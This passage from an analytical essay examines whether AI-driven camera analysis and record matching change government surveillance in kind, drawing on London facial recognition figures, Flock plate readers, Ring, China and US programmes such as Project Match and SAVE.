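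The formula also shows a weakness in a rule that Bankston and Soltani propose. Under it, US courts would find that a new tracking technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the older one. They admit that the number is somewhat arbitrary. If the benefits office's cost per file fell from $2,000 to $200, the drop would meet the threshold, but coverage would rise only from 0.05% to 0.5%, and nearly every claimant would be as obscure as before. A fall from $2 to $1 would let the office examine everyone without meeting the threshold. The rule works better in the case they had in mind, where police have already chosen a suspect and only the cost of following that person changes.

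### Patel's estimate for American cameras

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* in March 2026, during a dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. Patel thinks much mass surveillance is already legal in the United States and has been impractical only because no agency has enough staff to follow every camera or read every message. He estimated what it would cost for AI to watch every security camera in the country.

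Patel's estimate assumes 100 million cameras and a model that looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, or 3,153,600 frames per camera a year. Patel counts 1,000 tokens (the small units into which a model divides text or images) per frame, at a price of $0.10 per million tokens. Analyzing the frames then costs about $315 a year per camera and about $31.5 billion a year for all the cameras, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

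Patel also assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. The bill would then be about $3.2 billion after one year and $315 million after two. An agency with $1 billion a year, a budget chosen here for illustration, could cover about 3% of the cameras at first, 32% after one year, and all of them after two.

The price of tokens and how fast it falls are assumptions, and the rate of decline matters most. The table below uses slower rates but keeps the $1 billion budget and Patel's other figures.

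| Years after the estimate | Price falls tenfold a year | Price falls threefold a year | Price halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 32% | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 100% | 29% | 13% |
| 3 | 100% | 86% | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the cost of analysis fell much more slowly, full coverage would be delayed by only a few years. The number of cameras makes less difference. One estimate for 2018 was about 70 million cameras, which would lower the first year's bill to $22 billion. If the cost fell tenfold each year, the agency would still reach full coverage in the second year.

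The frame rate is a more serious weakness. Somebody walking at a normal pace covers about 14 metres in the ten seconds between frames, and could cross a narrow view without appearing in either one. Analysing a frame every second would catch more people but cost ten times as much, which at Patel's rate of decline would delay full coverage by a year. The estimate is therefore too rough to predict when the threshold will be reached, but it suggests that the cost of running the model will not protect people for very long.

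### What the estimate leaves out

Patel prices only the input tokens. The model must also produce output, and providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. A 50-token note on each frame would add 5% to the token count and probably raise the bill by more than that.

Access is a larger problem because most of the cameras belong to shops, landlords and householders, who would have to share their video voluntarily, sell it or be legally ordered to hand it over. Patel notes that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank or phone company, and that the government can buy such data in bulk. But bargaining with millions of camera owners would be slow unless a few companies already store the video for most of them. Hong Kong's police had connected only four private malls by the time they launched facial recognition.

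The agency would also have to move and store the pictures. If a frame is 100 kilobytes, each camera sends only 10 kilobytes a second, which an ordinary internet connection can handle. Some cameras, though, record to a box on the premises and have no connection. A year of frames from every camera would fill about 32 exabytes, or 32 million one-terabyte drives. Deleting frames after 31 days, as Hong Kong's police do with footage, would cut that to under 3 exabytes, and keeping only the model's notes would cut it much further.

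Handling the model's errors could easily cost more than running it. Suppose the model raises a false alarm on one frame in a million, which would be very good performance. At 315 trillion frames a year, that is 315 million false alarms, or 864,000 a day. If a person needs five minutes to dismiss each one, the agency needs 9,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. At Bankston and Soltani's $50 an hour, they would cost about $1.3 billion a year, which is more than the $1 billion budget and four times the cost of running the model after two tenfold price falls.

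Mistakes also harm people outside the agency. *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that police in Arkansas held a young couple with a baby at gunpoint after a licence plate reader wrongly flagged their car as stolen. An agency can save money on checking by letting more false alarms through to officers on the street, but its budget will not include the harm to the people they stop.

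### Whether the bottleneck only moves

One objection to the whole argument, which these figures support, is that cheap analysis only moves the bottleneck from watching to acting. Officers still have to make arrests, and courts still have to hear cases. A police force that could arrest 100 people a week before it had AI may still be able to arrest only 100 afterwards, however many alerts it receives.

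The Stasi's record gives this objection some support. In 1987 Perleberg's officers held 2,787 meetings with informants, who wrote more than 5,000 reports. Bruce writes that the Stasi rewarded officers for the number of informants and meetings and cared less about quality. This information did not save the regime. When crowds occupied Stasi offices after the Wall opened, the heavily armed staff did not resist, according to the Bundesarchiv.

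A police force that can pursue no more people than before may still gain power if AI gives it many more people to choose from. Suppose the police in a town of 10,000 adults can pursue 100 offences a year. Working by hand, they learn of 150. With AI covering the whole town, they learn of 4,000, mostly trivial and committed by almost as many people, but they still pursue only 100. They can now find a genuine offence by a large share of the residents, including a journalist or a rival of the mayor. They could also use the longer list to concentrate on the most serious crimes, which would make the town better off. The outcome depends on who chooses the 100 cases and whether anyone outside the force checks the choice.

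Some penalties also take little labour to impose. An arrest requires officers, but a computer can send a fine or stop a benefit payment with very little labour. For penalties like these, enforcement may not replace analysis as the bottleneck.

### Limits that deserve to go

Practical limits often protect the wrong people. The journalists who wanted Medico's rap sheet were investigating a defence contractor and a corrupt congressman, and the obscurity of old court records made their work harder. If nobody reads FinCEN's reports, money launderers benefit, and much of the work by the firms that write them is wasted. Surden accepts that structural constraints prevent harmless and useful conduct along with the unwanted kind, because they make searching harder for everyone, whatever their reason.

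Limited coverage does not guarantee good reasons for suspicion either. Bruce reports that in 1955, 30 to 50% of the Stasi's major operations against suspected opponents began with anonymous tips. In one case from that decade, a man of 70 told the Stasi that his cleaning lady was a Western spy. Officers investigated for a year before establishing that she was not a spy and that he had denounced her because she refused a physical relationship with him. An authority that cannot look at everyone needs some other source of suspicions, and that source can be a malicious neighbour. A system that examines everybody by the same criteria could in some cases be fairer.

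Some people go further and argue for cameras almost everywhere. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a writer named Lehman believes they would deter crime and so reduce the number of people who enter the justice system. Cato replies that the same logic would justify a camera on Lehman's house, and officials could then record when the children leave for school. That is a real drawback, but it does not refute the claim about deterrence, which has to be tested against evidence. A town could reasonably want cameras on a street with many robberies and still object to a record of everyone who walks along it.

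For this reason, Surden does not recommend keeping every practical limit. When technology removes one, legislators can ask which conduct it usefully prevented and forbid only that. For instance, a court could put most of its records online after removing social security numbers.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, propose a different kind of replacement, a cap on how many searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. If the law allows K examinations, coverage becomes the smallest of 1, B/(cN) and K/N. Once K/N is the smallest, further falls in cost do not increase coverage, and police again have to choose what to examine.

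The effect of such a cap depends heavily on what counts as one search. Suppose the law allows 1,000 face searches a year, and each compares a suspect's face with everyone who passed any of 11,000 cameras. The police could stay within the cap and still examine the whole city 1,000 times.

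## Cameras: from recording to recognising and searching

A shop camera in the 1980s fed a video recorder in a back room, and hardly anyone watched the tapes. Stanley (2019), in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that cameras became cheaper, sharper and far more common over the next few decades without changing what it meant to be filmed. People expected a camera to record them but did not expect anyone to watch the footage unless something dramatic happened. Adding software to the same cameras can change that expectation, which makes cameras a good test of premise 1, that the authority collects nothing new.

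### What a camera network does by itself

Without software, somebody has to watch the footage live or go through it after an event. Live watching works badly. Stanley cites security experts at the US Justice Department who found that most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes in front of a screen.

Footage is more useful after a crime has happened. The criminologist Matthew Ashby studied 251,195 crimes that the British Transport Police recorded on the railways between 2011 and 2015. Investigators had footage in 45% of the cases and found it useful in 29% of all cases. Stations have many more cameras than most streets, so other police forces would probably have had useful footage less often.

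Cameras also prevent some crime. In a 2019 review, Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues combined 76 evaluations from four decades of research. Crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras compared with places without. The effect was largest in car parks, and they found no significant effect on violent crime. Schemes in which staff actively watched the screens did better than schemes that only recorded. This suggests that many cameras achieved little because nobody was watching, which is a point in favour of adding AI, since software can watch cheaply.

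### What each kind of software adds

**Number-plate reading** software finds the plate in an image, converts it to text and attaches the time and place. It can compare the plate with a list of stolen cars and discard the reading if there is no match, or it can keep every reading. If it keeps them all, premise 1 is doubtful even if the camera is old, because the authority now holds a log of journeys that it did not have before.

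**Facial recognition** can be live or retrospective, and Hong Kong's police use both. Live recognition checks passing faces against a watchlist, which the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page describes as a list of people the police seek. Retrospective recognition can find a known face in footage or identify an unknown one. Leicestershire Police, for instance, compare images with an existing database, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

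**Tracking across cameras** can work without seeing faces. The software describes each pedestrian's clothing and build as a list of numbers, and links two sightings if the lists are similar and the person could have walked from one camera to the other in that time. Stanley reported in 2019 that this was still hard for computers because of poor light, cluttered backgrounds and changes of posture. People also change their clothes, which better software cannot fix, so the method can follow somebody for an afternoon but usually needs a face or a number plate to find them again the next day.

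**Searching by description** is the newest addition. A model converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that the list for "red hat and blue jacket" is close to the list for a picture of a man wearing them. The system then shows the closest frames first. Unlike a plate reader, which can only read plates, it doesn't need anyone to decide in advance what it should look for.

Yamanouchi (2026) reports in *How AI is used in the Atlanta airport’s vast surveillance camera network* that the airport added this kind of search to cameras it already had. The airport has about 7,000 cameras, and the software covers those in some of the busiest areas. If a man ran away from an abandoned bag, guards used to look for him camera by camera. Now they can search by entering what he was wearing. The airport says that since June 2026 it has cut its response time for some incidents to a quarter of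 what it was. The software also alerts staff when a car waits too long at the kerb and helps them find footage that members of the public request under open records law. The airport's chief information officer says the software cannot recognise who a person is.

### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publish unusually detailed figures. They park a van with cameras on a busy street for a few hours, and officers stand nearby to stop anyone the system flags. The force makes a new watchlist for each deployment and deletes it afterwards. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of passers-by who are not on the list.

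The table compares the year from September 2024 with most of 2026. For the earlier year, the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the numbers of faces, false alerts and arrests, and Jacques's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025) gives the numbers of deployments and alerts. The 2026 totals are approximate because they are sums of the rows in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every deployment.

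| | September 2024 to September 2025 | 6 January to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | about 295 |
| Faces scanned | over 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | about 2,880 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 10 | 17 |
| Arrests | 962 | about 1,500 |

The Met went from about four deployments a week to about seven, and the error rate hardly changed. "Faces" counts each pass by a camera, so a commuter who walks by twice is counted twice. About half the alerts led to an arrest. Many of the others did not require one, because the watchlists include people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop only to check that they are obeying the conditions.

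These results support the police's case. More than a quarter of the arrests in the earlier year were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The Met say nobody has ever been arrested because of a false alert. Of the ten people wrongly flagged that year, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. In 2026 the force defeated a court challenge to its policy, by which time it had made more than 2,100 arrests with the technology, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

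The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of those ten people were black. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, an unbiased system would produce eight or more black people out of ten about 5% of the time. If a third were, the figure would be about 0.3%. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, since a false alert occurs when a passer-by resembles somebody on it. Ten cases are too few to show whether the system is biased, but they are not reassuring.

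The evidence that facial recognition reduces crime is weaker than the evidence that it finds people. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts and similar structures at two places in Croydon, south London, instead of using a van. According to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026), about 470,000 people passed the cameras, the system gave one false alert, and officers made 173 arrests. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier.

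The Met do not compare Croydon with a similar area without the cameras, so crime might have fallen anyway. They chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and unusually high crime rates often fall back towards the average. An arrest every 35 minutes also implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours, or 2% of the six months. Arresting 173 wanted people could still have prevented many offences, but the figures are not enough to work out how many.

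London's Metropolitan Police is nevertheless expanding its use of live facial recognition. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the force planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, and that its commissioner also wanted AI to analyse CCTV footage. Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026) reports that in November the force began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can photograph a suspect with a phone, without consent, and compare the picture with a million custody images. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) objects to these scans as intrusive.

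### What a small error rate does when police scan everyone

The Met describe their error rate as 0.0003%, which is the share of faces that produce a false alert. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know something different, namely the chance that this alert is wrong. If the system scans N faces, gives false alerts at a rate f per face and gives T true alerts, then:

share of alerts that are false = fN / (fN + T)

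In the 2026 figures, fN is 17 and T is about 2,860, so about 0.6% of alerts, or one in 170, are false. The log lists another 50 or so alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of these were wrong, the false share would be only 2.3%, so officers can reasonably take such alerts seriously.

The share is low partly because the Met scan few people and choose where to scan them. If cameras all over London scanned everyone all day, and nine million people each passed ten cameras, the system would scan 90 million faces a day. At the 2026 rate of one false alert per 270,000 faces, it would give about 330 false alerts a day, or 120,000 a year.

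True alerts would not grow in the same way. There might be thousands in the first few days, since the watchlist holds about 18,500 people. But people leave the list once police arrest them, so the number of true alerts would then depend on how quickly courts and detectives add new names. If the cameras found 50 newly added people a day, 330 of every 380 alerts (87%) would be false, even though the software was as accurate as before.

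The figures of ten cameras and 50 new names are only illustrative, and police could manage the problem. Checking 330 alerts at five minutes each would take staff about 28 hours, a small burden for a large force. Police could also set a stricter threshold than the current 0.64 and accept that the system would miss more wanted people. Most of the harm would fall on people wrongly flagged, especially those who look like somebody on the list and would be flagged repeatedly.

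The length of the watchlist also matters, because the system compares each passer-by with everyone on it. If false alerts rise in proportion to the list, replacing the watchlist of 18,500 people with the million custody images would produce about 18,000 false alerts a day. The handheld trial avoids this because an officer checks one person at a time. But quoting the error rate from the vans to support a system that scanned the whole city against the whole archive would be a mistake.

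### Flock's network of plate readers

Flock Safety, an American company, rents cameras to police forces, businesses and residents' associations. It had more than 120,000 plate readers in 49 states by December 2026, according to *120,000 Plate Readers* (2026) by DeFlock The USA, a group that campaigns against them. *20 Billion Scans a Month* (2026), from the same group, reports 20 billion readings a month. That averages about 70 for each of the roughly 285 million vehicles registered in the United States, though a car in a city with many cameras will have far more and many rural cars none.

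*Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Flock's cameras log a vehicle's make, model, colour and distinguishing details as well as its plate. An officer can describe a car in ordinary words, including details such as a bumper sticker, and search thousands of jurisdictions at once. Before such networks, a detective who wanted to trace a car through 20 towns had to contact 20 police forces, any of which could ask for the reason.

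A murder case shows how much this can help. In December 2025 a gunman killed two people at Brown University, in Rhode Island. Police had a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates, but no name and no plate number. They searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month. The records gave them the plate number, which led them to a rental company, and within a week they had traced the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire. The search worked only because the cameras had recorded the car before anybody had a reason to look for it.

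The same records can be abused. Christopher Goodson, a police officer in Florida, is accused of making more than 700 unauthorised searches for his estranged wife's car between September 2024 and June 2026. He was not arrested until August 2026. In its 20 November issue, Crow's Nest counted four officers who had been charged or had resigned over misuse of plate-reader data. Flock keeps a log of searches, which helps to prove such cases, but the log only protects people if someone reads it.

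Other searches were official but far from the purpose most towns had in mind. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman, giving as its reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The site also found that local police had run thousands of searches connected with immigration enforcement, some for federal agents who had no contract with Flock. A town council that bought cameras to catch car thieves had not necessarily agreed to either use.

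Flock says its customers own the data and that it usually deletes them after 30 days. According to Gioino, however, the inspector general of the Los Angeles police found at least one contract that lets the company keep data for five years and use them for any purpose.

Opposition has grown quickly. Gioino counted 82 terminated contracts since 2021, while TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), published six days later, cites a campaign group's count of 214 cities and counties, including 90 in August 2026. The gap is larger than those 90, so the two counts must define a cancellation differently. The larger count is still only about 4% of the more than 5,000 communities where Flock operates. *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some of the cities that left have moved to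 Flock's competitors, which privacy experts think are no better. Still, the cancellations are evidence that people do not always get used to surveillance. Towns accepted the cameras one at a time, and some have begun to reconsider now that they can see the whole network.

### Ring and the lost dog

Amazon's Ring sells doorbells and outdoor cameras to householders, who decide separately to film their own front steps. In late 2025 it introduced Search Party, which can search recordings from many of these cameras together. When someone reports a lost dog in Ring's app, software looks for the animal in recent recordings from nearby outdoor cameras. If it finds a likely match, it notifies the camera's owner, who can choose whether to share the clip. Ring turned the feature on by default for eligible cameras, so owners' recordings could be searched without their having decided to take part.

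Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl in February 2026. Many viewers found the advertisement alarming, because a network that can find a dog could presumably find a person. Ring replied that Search Party cannot process human biometrics. A separate Ring feature, Familiar Faces, does recognise regular visitors, but each owner has to turn it on. Within days of the broadcast, Ring and Flock called off a planned partnership that would have let police use Flock's software to ask Ring owners for video. The companies said the integration would have taken more time and money than expected and had never gone live.

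Critics had no evidence that anyone had used Ring's Search Party to look for a person, but they feared that searching for people would come next. This would take little technical change, since software that finds a brown dog with a white chest differs little from software that finds a man in a brown coat. Ring's decision about what users may search for prevents this, and Ring can change that decision with an update.

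### Unrest and facial recognition in China

Most of the evidence so far concerns what police can find. In "AI-tocracy" (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined whether facial recognition also strengthens a government's hold on power. They combined records of almost three million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports.

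They first compared what local governments bought before and after unrest. In the quarter after an episode, governments bought more facial recognition technology for public security and more of the high-resolution cameras that go with it. Local officials apparently saw the technology as a way to deal with protest.

Whether facial recognition reduced unrest is harder to establish, because places that buy more of it may differ in many other ways. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how readily people protest and which local officials do not control. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition than it did elsewhere. The firms also gained, producing about 49% more software in the two years after they won a government contract than before it.

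This is among the best evidence that adding recognition to cameras can affect politics, but the second finding is indirect. Police who buy facial recognition may also hire informants or train riot squads, and the weather method cannot fully separate the effects of these measures. The protest data come from news reports, so protests would also seem to decline if officials in the same places became better at suppressing news. The study also describes a state that was willing to punish protesters, so it gives little indication of what effect the same software would have where courts and newspapers are independent.

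### Systems that disappointed

France officially tested the opposite approach, using software that monitored crowds but was not allowed to recognise faces. A law of May 2023 permitted its use at the Paris Olympics and other large events until March 2025. The software could be used to detect eight things, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, people who had fallen, dangerously dense crowds and people entering closed areas. An independent committee under Christian Vigouroux, a senior judge, evaluated the results.

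The committee found that performance varied greatly with the task, the operator and the position of the cameras. The software was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas, inconsistent at estimating crowd density, and bad at detecting abandoned objects. Staff at the national railway, SNCF, considered only 21 of 270 abandoned-object alerts relevant, and 62% were false. The government still asked parliament to extend the experiment.

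The incremental argument was right here because the software did not work well enough to change what the authority could find out. It was supposed to give the operators the equivalent of thousands of people watching constantly, but for several tasks it gave them a list of mistakes to check. These results are from 2024, however, and models that handle images have improved so much since then that the results are a poor guide to what a similar test would find now.

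An accurate facial recognition system can still lead to no arrests. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial of live facial recognition at London stations. The system scanned more than 500,000 faces and gave only one false match, but it led directly to no arrests. At the Met's 2026 rate, scanning that many faces would have led to about 160 arrests. The difference is probably due more to whom the police were looking for, and where, than to the software.

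Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that in a test at one setting, the system correctly identified 94% of black men on a watchlist and 86% of white men. This is unfair because a white man on the watchlist was more than twice as likely as a black man to pass undetected, although the usual concern is that such software wrongly flags more black people. Nobody could detect this kind of imbalance from the Met's deployment log, because the number of wanted people the cameras missed is unknown.

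### Which additions changed the kind

The four questions from earlier are who is affected, what can be asked, whose cooperation the authority needs and which restraints still work. The answers differ from one addition to another, even when the cameras are the same.

| Addition | Answers that change | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about cars waiting at Atlanta's kerb | None | Degree |
| Checking plates against a list of stolen cars and keeping nothing | None | Degree |
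| Keeping plate readings and sharing them between forces | All four | Kind |
| Live facial recognition from vans in London | Who is affected, what can be asked | Kind |
| Moving those cameras from vans to lampposts | None so far | Degree |
| Retrospective face search across a city's footage | Who is affected, what can be asked, restraints | Kind |
| Handheld face checks | Whose cooperation | Kind |
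| Description search at Atlanta's airport | None so far | Degree |
| Ring's Search Party | What can be asked, whose cooperation | Kind |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. A plate reader that keeps nothing is classed as a change of degree and a facial recognition van as a change of character, though both check everyone who passes and discard non-matches. The reason is that plates exist for officers to read, and officers have long called in the numbers of passing cars to check them against a list, but no officer could memorise 18,500 faces. The van therefore lets police make a comparison they could not make before, and it subjects every pedestrian to an identity check that they would previously have noticed.

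The handheld check changes only the answer to whose cooperation the police need. An officer who wanted to know a stranger's name used to depend largely on the stranger giving it truthfully, or on taking fingerprints. Now a photograph may be enough. People who think suspects should never have been able to hide their names will consider this change an improvement.

Atlanta's description search is a borderline case. So far, guards use it for the sort of incident they used to handle by eye, and a fourfold gain in speed does not by itself make a new kind of system. If the airport began searching for everyone who wore a certain political slogan last month, it would be doing something no guard would have attempted. The software would not need to change, so whether the search changes the character of the camera system depends on the airport's rules about searches as well as on what the vendor sold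 it.

The Met turns on its fixed lamppost cameras only when officers are on the street to respond, so the number of officers still limits how many people the force can scan. When it relied on vans, it could also scan only as many streets at once as it had vans. A camera already on a lamppost costs little to leave running, so now it is mainly the Met's own policy that keeps it off for the rest of the day.

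## Records: from looking up one file to searching them all

Premise 1, that the authority collects nothing new, is easier to defend for records than for plate readers that log journeys. When two agencies compare lists they already hold, nobody has to fill in another form, but the comparison can produce a fact that neither list contained. A payroll shows that a woman earns a salary and a welfare register shows that she receives a benefit, but only someone who compares them learns that she has both.

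### A study that found little change

Americans argued about this before most government records were on computers. Proposals in the 1960s called for a federal data centre that would combine different agencies' information about each person, probably under the person's Social Security number. The idea caused a public outcry and did not survive hearings in Congress, according to the court ruling in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (Sooknanan, 2026), discussed below.

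The best evidence that computers changed less than people feared comes from *Databanks in a free society* (Westin and Baker, 1972), the report of a National Academy of Sciences project. The project's staff visited 55 organisations that were advanced in their use of computers, including government agencies, police forces, banks and hospitals. At each one they asked what the organisation had recorded about people before it had a computer, who could see the files, and what had changed since. They wrote detailed accounts of 14 of these organisations, and more than 1,500 others answered a postal survey.

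The organisations had mostly moved their existing files onto computers and kept the same rules. They did not collect much more about each person. Some of the most sensitive material, such as investigators' written reports, stayed on paper because it was expensive to code. Plans to merge many files into one large databank had often fallen behind or failed. Each organisation shared its records as freely or as sparingly as it had before.

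This is good evidence for the incremental argument. Westin and Baker compared practice before and after computerisation, which few of those warning about computers had done, and they chose organisations where any change should have appeared early. Most answers to the four questions about a system's character stayed the same.

But they studied organisations one at a time, so their design was less suited to finding changes that occur when two organisations compare files. They also recommended going beyond existing rules by letting people see and challenge their records and having legislators set rules for sharing, because computers had carried over the old unfairness along with the old safeguards.

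In 1973, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which lists Westin and Baker's report among several whose concerns the committee shared. Congress passed the Privacy Act the next year. According to *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, the bill behind it covered paper files as well as computers, and one of its aims was to prevent overbroad investigations of law-abiding citizens.

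The Privacy Act generally stops a federal agency from disclosing a person's record, even to another agency, without that person's consent. One exception is a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. How much agencies can share under this exception depends heavily on how broadly officials read the word "compatible".

### Project Match

In 1977 Joseph Califano, the secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, announced a nationwide search for federal employees who were drawing welfare they were not entitled to. The benefit was Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash payment for poor families. *Project Match* (Jacobson, 1977), a memo to the government's personnel directors, described the search as a programme to "expose" such employees.

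The method was computer matching, which automatically compares two whole sets of records to find people who appear in both or whose entries conflict. HEW had a list of federal employees and a list of welfare recipients, and a computer could print every name that appeared on both. Before this, a welfare officer who doubted a claim would have asked about that one claimant. Now officials checked everybody on the payroll before they had a reason to suspect anyone.

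Time reported that the computers compared 1.8 million civilian employees with the welfare rolls of 21 states and found 26,334 names on both lists, about 1.5% of the employees. Appearing on both lists was not an offence, because a badly paid employee with children could qualify for welfare. A pilot among HEW's own staff in Washington produced 216 matches. Of these, 77 people were ineligible and 39 were receiving too much welfare, together 54% of the matches. If the national matches had divided the same way, about 14,000 would have involved improper payments and about 12,000 would not.

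Project Match found real overpayments, and premise 1 was literally true of it, since every fact came from a file the government already had. But it changed the answers to at least three of the four questions. It affected all 1.8 million employees, including those who had never had any contact with a welfare office. Officials could find out who was on both lists, which neither agency could have done from its own files. They also didn't need the cooperation of a caseworker who suspected someone.

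The Privacy Act was supposed to keep records gathered for one purpose from being used for another. But agencies matched records across databases under the Act's exception for "routine use", reasoning that catching fraud was compatible with running a payroll. This broad reading of the exception permits almost any match that might catch a wrongdoer.

More matching soon followed. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had been planning to compare the welfare rolls with those for food stamps and for a benefit for elderly and disabled people. According to GAO's *Review of the National Recipient System* (1979), HEW then proposed a national system to check welfare applicants against records from other sources, at a cost of about $38 million over five years.

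### The 1988 Act

Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. An agency may now disclose records for a matching programme only under a written agreement that includes the justification for the match and its likely savings. The agency's Data Integrity Board, made up of its own senior officials, must approve the agreement. The agency that receives the records may not copy them or pass them on unless a law requires it or it is necessary for the match. Before cutting someone's benefit because of a match, an agency generally has to verify the information, notify the person and give them time to contest it.

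Congress added that the Act does not authorise a national data bank combining information from other agencies' systems, or direct links between those systems. These provisions only make sense if comparing records can do harm that collecting them did not. So legislators had rejected premise 1 as a sufficient defence long before anyone added AI to government files.

The new procedure was weaker in practice than on paper. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) reports that the boards had not refused or cancelled any match as a result of it. The auditors also found that agencies were not reviewing proposals fully, and saw no evidence that boards used privacy requirements to decide, so the lack of refusals is weak evidence that agencies had stopped proposing bad matches. By the mid-1990s, agencies used matching routinely. The White House's *1994/1995 Computer Matching Table* includes programmes to find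 soldiers who owed money to the Department of Agriculture and to check who qualified for education benefits.

The Act's scope is also narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* describes it as covering matches that serve federal benefit programmes or use federal personnel and payroll records. An official who wants to check a list of voters could argue that the check does neither.

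### SAVE before and after 2025

The largest recent test of premise 1 involves the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system. Congress created it in 1986 so that benefits offices could verify the immigration status of noncitizen applicants, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) now runs it. States have also used it since 2005 to check voters' citizenship. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give election officials better access to such checks, and in May DHS launched a new version. The two versions differ in four ways, according to Sooknanan and to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

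| | Before May 2025 | Since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People a user can check | Mostly people with immigration records | Nearly anyone with a Social Security number, including citizens by birth |
| How the user identifies them | An immigration number issued by DHS | Name, birth date and all or part of a Social Security number |
| People per search | One | A whole list |
| Records searched | Immigration records of DHS and two other departments | The same, plus the Social Security Administration's main file |

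In 2024, a county clerk who wanted to check a voter's citizenship needed that person's immigration number, which states often did not have, and could enter only one person at a time. Even at two minutes each, checking the 18 million voter registrations in Texas would have taken 600,000 hours, or about 300 years of one clerk's working time.

Today an official fills in a spreadsheet of voters and uploads it to SAVE, which sends the details to the Social Security Administration. The agency compares them with its own file and returns a citizenship code for each person, along with any signs that the person was born abroad or has died. If the file does not confirm that someone is a living citizen, and an immigration number is available, SAVE automatically checks 16 more federal systems. An analyst then reviews any case that is still unresolved. If there is no immigration number, the automatic search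 stops and SAVE prompts the state for more information. The state is supposed to contact the voter for proof of citizenship.

SAVE is a useful case because none of this requires AI, so we can see the effect of searching everyone separately from the effect of clever software. The answers to all four questions have changed. The check now covers people who never dealt with an immigration office, and a state can ask which people on its entire roll lack confirmed citizenship. Nobody has to supply an immigration number, and searches are no longer limited to one at a time.

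Premise 1 is also ambiguous here. Whether the authority "collects nothing new" depends on whether the authority is one department or the whole federal government. The government as a whole gathers no new facts, because the Social Security Administration already had them. But the D.C. Circuit notes that if a state submits only the last four digits of a voter's Social Security number and the file contains a match, the agency sends DHS the full number for DHS's own records. DHS then has information about a citizen by birth that it did not have before.

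Other federal projects raise the same question. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to let DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, see personal information at the Social Security Administration while a lawsuit continued (Totenberg, 2025). In July 2026 DHS wrote to four states about their public voter rolls. Michigan Public (2026) reports that DHS claimed to have found about 118,000 voters whose name, birth date, address and Social Security number matched a noncitizen in its files. Public voter rolls do not include Social Security numbers, so DHS must have combined them with another source.

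### Citizens whom SAVE failed to recognise

Immigrants often get a Social Security number before they become citizens, and they have no duty to tell the Social Security Administration when their status changes. Its records may therefore list a citizen as a foreigner for decades. The agency warned DHS that its citizenship data are accurate "for SSA's program purposes" but might be out of date for other purposes. In internal reviews in 2025, DHS acknowledged that inaccuracies could lead to false results.

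One plaintiff, Nel, came from South Africa at age eight and became a citizen at 16, when his parents did. He says he has voted regularly since he was 18. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in October 2025 he received what looked like junk mail, notifying him that a check of all 18 million Texas registrations had identified him as a potential noncitizen. The D.C. Circuit describes other Texans in the same position, some of whom lost their registrations. A citizen in Virginia had tried and failed to correct the file before an election.

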